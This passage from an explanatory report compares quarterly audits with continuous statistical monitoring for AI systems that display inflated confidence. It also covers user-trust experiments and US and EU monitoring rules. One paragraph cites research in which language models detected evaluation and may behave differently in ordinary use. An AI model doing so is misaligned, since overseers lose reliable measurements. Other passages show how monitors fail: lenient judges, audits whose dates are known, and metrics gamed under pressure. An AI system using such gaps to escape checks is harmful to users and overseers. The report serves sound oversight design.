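A record of displayed probabilities and outcomes can establish that a bias exists, how large it is and roughly when it began, but several causes can produce the same record. When rain follows only 5.5% of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance, a manager may have ordered the probability raised, a program may have raised it, or the forecasters may have believed the chance was 20%. With patients, effective treatment may also have prevented the predicted outcomes.

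The timing of a gap helps narrow down its possible causes. A gap that appears on the day of a software release probably comes from the software, while one that grows over several years is better explained by a change in patients or borrowers. Comparing edited and unedited forecasts can also help. The Weather Channel's forecasters rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so Bickel and Kim could see that the edited forecasts had more skill but also had the bias in the low figures. But the edited and unedited forecasts were for different days ahead, so the comparison at most suggests that editing caused these differences.

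The developer of an AI system can monitor it better than an outside checker can by saving the internal score, the version of every step that changed the score, and what the user did after each answer. The record of users' actions helps the developer tell a wrong prediction from a warning that led the user to prevent the predicted outcome. To learn whether someone wanted the reported confidence to be high, an investigator still has to read the company's documents or ask the people who set it.

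## Sample audits and continuous monitoring compared

An organisation that can check only some of a system's answers has to decide when to check them. It can save the checks for a large audit every few months, or spread them out and feed each result into a continuous monitor. The fairest comparison gives both methods the same number of checks.

### One update and 9,000 checks

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day and staff can check whether 100 of them are right, which amounts to 9,000 checks in a 90-day quarter. The system displays 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. An update then lowers its accuracy to 80%, but the system still displays 90% confidence.

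An audit of 9,000 answers given after the update would measure accuracy to within about 0.8 points, so it would easily detect a 10-point bias. But the update can come at any time in the quarter, so the bias lasts 45 days on average before the next audit. In that time the system gives 450,000 answers, of which 90,000 are wrong, twice the 45,000 that the display would have led users to expect.

The one-sided e-process described earlier, a running bet against the display, uses the same checks as they come in. If it starts on the day of the update, it typically raises an alarm after about 68 checked answers, which takes less than a day. The system gives about 7,000 answers in that time.

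The audit can be slower than this in practice. Staff who check 100 answers a day would need all of the next quarter to check 9,000, so the organisation has to bring in more people. Even at 900 checks a day, the work takes ten days, during which the system gives another 100,000 answers. The auditor also has to decide which dates to sample. If the sample covers the whole quarter, an update in the last five days will probably go unnoticed until the next audit, because too few of the sampled answers come after it.

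The e-process loses much of its lead over the audit when the bias is small. If the system displays 83% confidence and is right 80% of the time, the e-process needs about 980 checked answers, or ten days, to raise an alarm, even with a bet sized for a 3-point bias. With the larger bet used for the 10-point bias, it would probably never raise one. The audit would still detect the bias easily, because a 3-point gap is about seven times the audit's standard error.

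### When nobody knows the date of the change

The fast results depend on starting the e-process on the day of the update. If it has been running since the start of the quarter, the good calibration before the update delays detection, and the remedies for that have drawbacks. The table shows approximate delays for a bias that begins after 90 well-calibrated days, with 100 checks a day and the bet sized correctly for each bias.

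| Method | Display 90%, accuracy 80% | Display 83%, accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit (average for an update at a random time) | 45 days | 45 days |
| E-process started on the day of the update | 0.7 days | 10 days |
| E-process with one running total | 75 days | 96 days |
| E-process with weighted restarts | 5 days | 69 days |
| E-process with the CUSUM reset and an average run length of at least a year | 2.4 days | 34 days |

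With one running total, the e-process is slower than the quarterly audit. Restarts reduce the delay to a few days for the 10-point bias. For the 3-point bias, the restarted version with a lifetime limit on false alarms still takes longer than the average wait for an audit. Continuous monitoring with restarts is therefore much faster than auditing for large biases but has little or no advantage for small ones.

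More frequent audits would also bring detection times much closer to those of continuous monitoring. A team could check 700 answers a week and divide a 5% yearly false-alarm risk among the 52 audits. It would then raise an alarm when measured overconfidence exceeded about 3.5 points, and find the 10-point bias after about six days on average, almost as soon as the e-process with weighted restarts. If the team knows the release date, it can audit the new version immediately. The first day's 100 checks have about an 80% chance of revealing a 10-point bias. Much of the benefit of continuous monitoring comes from checking often, whatever the statistical method. The e-process also lets the team look at the result every day and carry evidence over from one week to the next.

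### Watching the display without outcomes

Both methods are limited to 100 answers a day because they require checking outcomes. A developer can compute the display gap (displayed confidence minus internal score) without outcomes, so it can be measured for all 10,000 answers. If the gap varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 20 points, its daily average has a standard error of only 0.2 points, and the developer can detect a rise of 1 point within a day.

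Whether this reveals a bias depends on what the update changed. Suppose a system was right 80% of the time and displayed 80% confidence, and then a software update raised the display to 90%. If the internal scores still average 80%, the display gap jumps from zero to 10 points on the first day. In the worked case, however, the model itself became less accurate. If its internal scores stayed at 90%, the display gap stays at zero, and only the checked answers can reveal the bias. The darkened food photographs described earlier produced a similar failure.

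A crude alarm threshold can miss small shifts that a large volume of data would otherwise reveal. Financial firms often compare the spread of their scores between two periods with the Population Stability Index. For each band of scores, this index multiplies the change in the band's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, and adds up the results. A common rule treats values above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that such rules have no theoretical basis or known error rates. Suppose a system shows 80% confidence on half its answers and 90% on the other half, and an update changes the split to 30% and 70%. The average confidence shown rises by 2 points, but the index is only 0.17, so the rule would not flag the change.

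Teams may also be tempted to rely on the display gap because it is easy to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where participants named two related hazards. These were the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where data are easy to get, and Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. A product team that has to keep the display gap at zero can do so by showing users the raw internal score, even if that score is far too high.

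### Where audits have the advantage

Both schemes check 9,000 answers a quarter, so if nothing changes during the quarter, the monitoring team can pool its outcomes into an estimate as precise as the audit's, although audits are usually described as more precise. The audit's advantage is that it can measure a single version of the system. If the developer released three versions in the quarter, the daily checks are divided among them, while an auditor can take all 9,000 answers from the current one.

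The answers checked before a monitor's alarm also give a poor estimate of the size of the bias. After 68 checked answers, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 9.5 points either side. The estimated gap will tend to be too large, because the monitor stops when the evidence happens to look strongest. The team needs a fresh sample before deciding how far to lower the displayed figures.

Audits are better suited to small groups of users. Under continuous monitoring, a group that makes up 1% of traffic gets about one check a day, so even a newly started e-process would take over two months to detect a 10-point bias in that group. An auditor can set aside 900 of the 9,000 checks for the group and measure the system's accuracy for it to within about 2.6 points.

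An audit team can also judge answers more carefully. Two people can judge each answer without seeing the displayed confidence, and a third can settle disagreements. Daily monitoring encourages quicker methods. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how to combine human annotation with a language model acting as judge, and the report cites a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale. A lenient judge can hide overstated confidence completely. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time. If the judge passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the system will appear to be right 90% of the time, so even daily checks with that judge would raise an alarm only by chance.

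An outside firm can carry out an audit, but the organisation's own staff usually run the daily monitoring. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Another described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events" and asked how to set up lasting arrangements for them.

### Where continuous checks have the advantage

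The strongest argument for continuous monitoring is that models can change without notice. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may not know when that model changes, so it cannot time an audit to follow the release. Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

Gradual changes cause a different problem for audits. If accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 80% over the quarter while the display stays at 90%, an audit that samples the whole quarter will find an average accuracy of 85% and a bias of 5 points, although the current bias is 10 points. An e-process with the CUSUM reset, set up as in the table, would typically raise an alarm around the middle of the quarter, when accuracy had fallen to about 85%.

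A known audit date also gives people time to prepare. A product team can postpone a risky release until the auditors have left, or make the display more cautious in the weeks the audit covers. An auditor can prevent some of this by keeping the sampling dates secret and drawing from a stored log of everything the system displayed. Daily checks leave no unmonitored period for a risky release or a less cautious display.

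Rao and colleagues cite research in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests they may behave differently in ordinary use. This is a problem for any check that relies on special test questions. Checking answers that real users have already received avoids the problem, because nothing in the original request showed that the answer would be reviewed. Audits drawn from a log share this advantage with continuous monitoring.

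### Who holds the internal scores

A model's developer can record its internal scores. A company that uses the model through an online service gets only the scores the developer chooses to return, and the person reading the answer normally sees only what is displayed. Participants in the NIST workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues also cite a growing view among researchers that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals.

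Access matters most for finding the cause of a bias. As in Bickel and Kim's check of the rain forecasts, an outsider with only the displayed figures and the outcomes can show that there is a large bias but can't tell how much of it comes from the model.

An outsider can monitor an AI system by buying an ordinary account and, every day, asking new questions whose answers are easy to verify. If the account looks like any other, the provider cannot treat it differently. The main weakness is that these questions may be easier or harder than those of real users, so the measured gap applies only to questions of that kind.

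Asking the same questions every day would be cheaper, but the outcomes would not be suitable for an e-process, because a question that the system got wrong on Monday is likely to go wrong again on Tuesday. The e-process would count each repetition as new evidence, so a few questions that the system always gets wrong could trigger a false alarm even if it was well calibrated overall. Repeated questions are useful for detecting changes to the system. If the average confidence displayed for the same hundred questions rises from 82% to 90% overnight, the provider has probably changed something.

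An outsider can also ask the same question several times and use the agreement among the answers as an internal score. This requires no special access, but it multiplies the number of requests.

Auditing real users' answers requires the provider's cooperation and raises privacy questions. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. A provider could release only the displayed confidence and the outcome for each sampled answer, which is enough to calculate the total gap. The auditor would then have to trust the provider's judgement of which answers were right, unless the provider let the auditor inspect at least some of the text.

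### A combined scheme

The two methods can share a budget. In the worked case, the team could use 70 of its 100 daily checks for continuous monitoring and save the other 30, which gives 2,700 checks for a quarterly audit. That audit would measure overall accuracy to within about 1.5 points, which is less precise than before but still enough for most decisions. A workable routine would have five parts:

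1. *Record everything needed for later checks.* The software stores the displayed confidence, the internal score, the versions of the model and display software, and the kind of question for every answer.
2. *Watch the display on all 10,000 answers.* Staff look at the daily average and the display gap. A sudden jump is a reason to bring forward the outcome checks.
3. *Run an e-process on the 70 random checks.* One version runs all the time with restarts, to catch unannounced changes. The team also starts a fresh one at each known release. With 12 releases a year and a threshold of 240 instead of 20 for each, the chance of any false alarm from these fresh starts stays below 5% for the year, and the typical delay for the 10-point bias is still only about two days.
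4. *Measure the bias after an alarm.* The team draws a fresh random sample, perhaps 400 answers from the current version, before it changes the display. It can show a more cautious figure in the meantime.
5. *Audit each quarter.* People outside the product team choose the sample, include extra answers from small or high-risk groups, and judge them carefully. They also judge again some of the answers that the daily reviewers checked.

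The second judging in the last step measures how often the daily judges pass wrong answers and reject right ones. This reveals a lenient judge that would otherwise keep the monitor from raising an alert.

How checks are divided between daily monitoring and the quarterly audit should depend on the likely harm. More should go to monitoring if wrong answers do damage within hours, and to the audit if the main concern is a rare group of patients. When outcomes take a month to arrive, the delays for both methods grow by about a month, so the audit's extra delay matters less in proportion.

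### Whether users notice inflated confidence

A long delay would matter less if users noticed the inflated figures and discounted them, as they quickly did in one experiment. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people coloured moving dots for one second, then an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue, and the AI was right half the time.

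One group saw inflated confidence, typically about 88% for the AI's right answers and 50% for its wrong ones. These participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials, but only 19% in the last ten. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% between those two sets of trials. A group that saw uninflated confidence ended at 86%.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. After every trial, participants found out whether the AI had been right, and the figures separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an adviser only when they were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, a system could mislead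 them repeatedly and lose little of its influence.

In ordinary use, people could be slow to notice overstated confidence. In the worked case, one answer in five is wrong when the display implies one in ten. The e-process needs about 68 outcomes to establish this, and a person is unlikely to do better. Someone who asks five questions a day and learns the outcome of one of them would take more than two months to see 68 outcomes, longer than the average wait for a quarterly audit.

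Inflated confidence can lead people into mistakes. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the label matched whether the advice was right (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 when the label was misleading. Their measure of how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one was about three times as high for confident advice as for hesitant advice (0.46 against 0.14). Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, so satisfaction scores would be a poor substitute for checking outcomes.

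The 18-point difference does not isolate the effect of overconfidence, because the misleading labels also included low confidence in right answers and the two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning and question difficulty may have affected the results.

Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's final accuracy. That can happen when people give good advice too little weight, because a higher confidence figure encourages them to accept it. This is a weak argument for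 leaving an unplanned bias in place, because nobody has chosen the size of the bias to offset people's caution, and it also encourages them to accept more wrong answers.

### Whether trust recovers

Correcting the displayed confidence figures does not immediately restore users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence figure. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the outcome. The control group saw only reasonably calibrated figures. Another group saw ten answers with calibrated figures, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more with calibrated figures.

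After seeing five confident errors, participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They earned about 4.0 cents per answer, compared with 5.2, because they bet less and judged the AI less accurately. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After nine confident errors, participants judged only 72% of the next answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group. By the final third of the game their accuracy had recovered to 84%, but their bets had barely recovered.

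When the errors affected only mathematics questions or only trivia questions, participants lowered their bets on both kinds, though more on the kind with the errors. A bias in one small group of questions could therefore make people less willing to rely on the system's other answers, even if the bias doesn't show up in an overall average.

These results probably exaggerate the speed of the loss. In the worked case, five answers in a row would all be wrong only about three times in 10,000, and many users would not learn of the errors. The whole game also took about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer intervals between uses might soften such reactions.

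Users who have learned to discount the displayed confidence will at first keep discounting it after the developer corrects it. Li and Steyvers model people's learning as a shift in log-odds, the same kind of correction that an auditor can fit to outcomes. A user who reads a displayed 90% as 80% has in effect multiplied the odds by 4/9. If the developer corrects the display to 80% without telling anyone, that user will initially read the new figure as 64%. A short notice that the figures have changed would be easy to add and might prevent this, though the experiment did not test such notices.

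When an alarm comes late, users who get no feedback keep relying on confidence figures that are too high, while those who see the errors may distrust the figures even after the developer corrects them.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Official documents increasingly call for monitoring after deployment, but they leave most of the choices above to the organisation. NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), surveys problems and sets no requirements. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. It defines monitoring as any measurement after deployment, "potentially" continuous, so a quarterly audit also counts.

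The report lists the frequency of checks among its open questions. Participants asked how often to run checks, whether events or dates should determine the schedule, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The worked case gives a partial answer for a confidence display, where the right frequency depends on how many answers the system gives each day, how large a bias matters and how much harm a wrong answer does. A daily check is less necessary for a system with ten users than for one with ten million.

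NIST AI 800-4 does not discuss calibration or the confidence that a system displays to users. It comes closest when it quotes researchers who consider expressing a model's uncertainty especially important in high-stakes uses, and a participant who complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. Its section on performance does cover missing or late outcomes and the difficulty of choosing a baseline, two of the main obstacles to measuring a total gap.

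Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires US federal agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists continuous performance monitoring, testing before deployment, impact assessments and opportunities for human intervention among these practices. If a high-impact system does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. Agencies had 365 days from the memorandum's issue on 3 April 2025 to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

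The memorandum's opening directive and its rules on scope and agency AI strategies do not mention calibration or displayed confidence, and Brookings does not list calibration as a separate practice. An agency could still treat a large total gap as poor performance. The memorandum also tells agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data in their AI contracts and encourages them to track the performance of systems they buy. To monitor a confidence display, an agency could contractually require the vendor to supply confidence scores and version numbers with each answer.

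Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article does not specify how often providers must check their systems, and it does not mention calibration or displayed confidence.

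The provider often has the scores but lacks data on outcomes, which the customer holds. A hospital, for example, knows which patients became ill. Article 72 addresses this by allowing the provider's monitoring to use data from the organisations that deploy the system, although police and other law-enforcement bodies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. For certain systems, financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance may build the new monitoring into their existing arrangements.

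Most of this has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so some providers may receive the guidance only three months before the first of those dates.

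Such rules also tend to assume that outcomes are available. Solozobov points out that both the AI Act and banking standards expect continuing checks in fields where the true result may take months to appear. A provider can meet a monitoring duty by collecting scores every day and still have no evidence that the confidence it displays is right.
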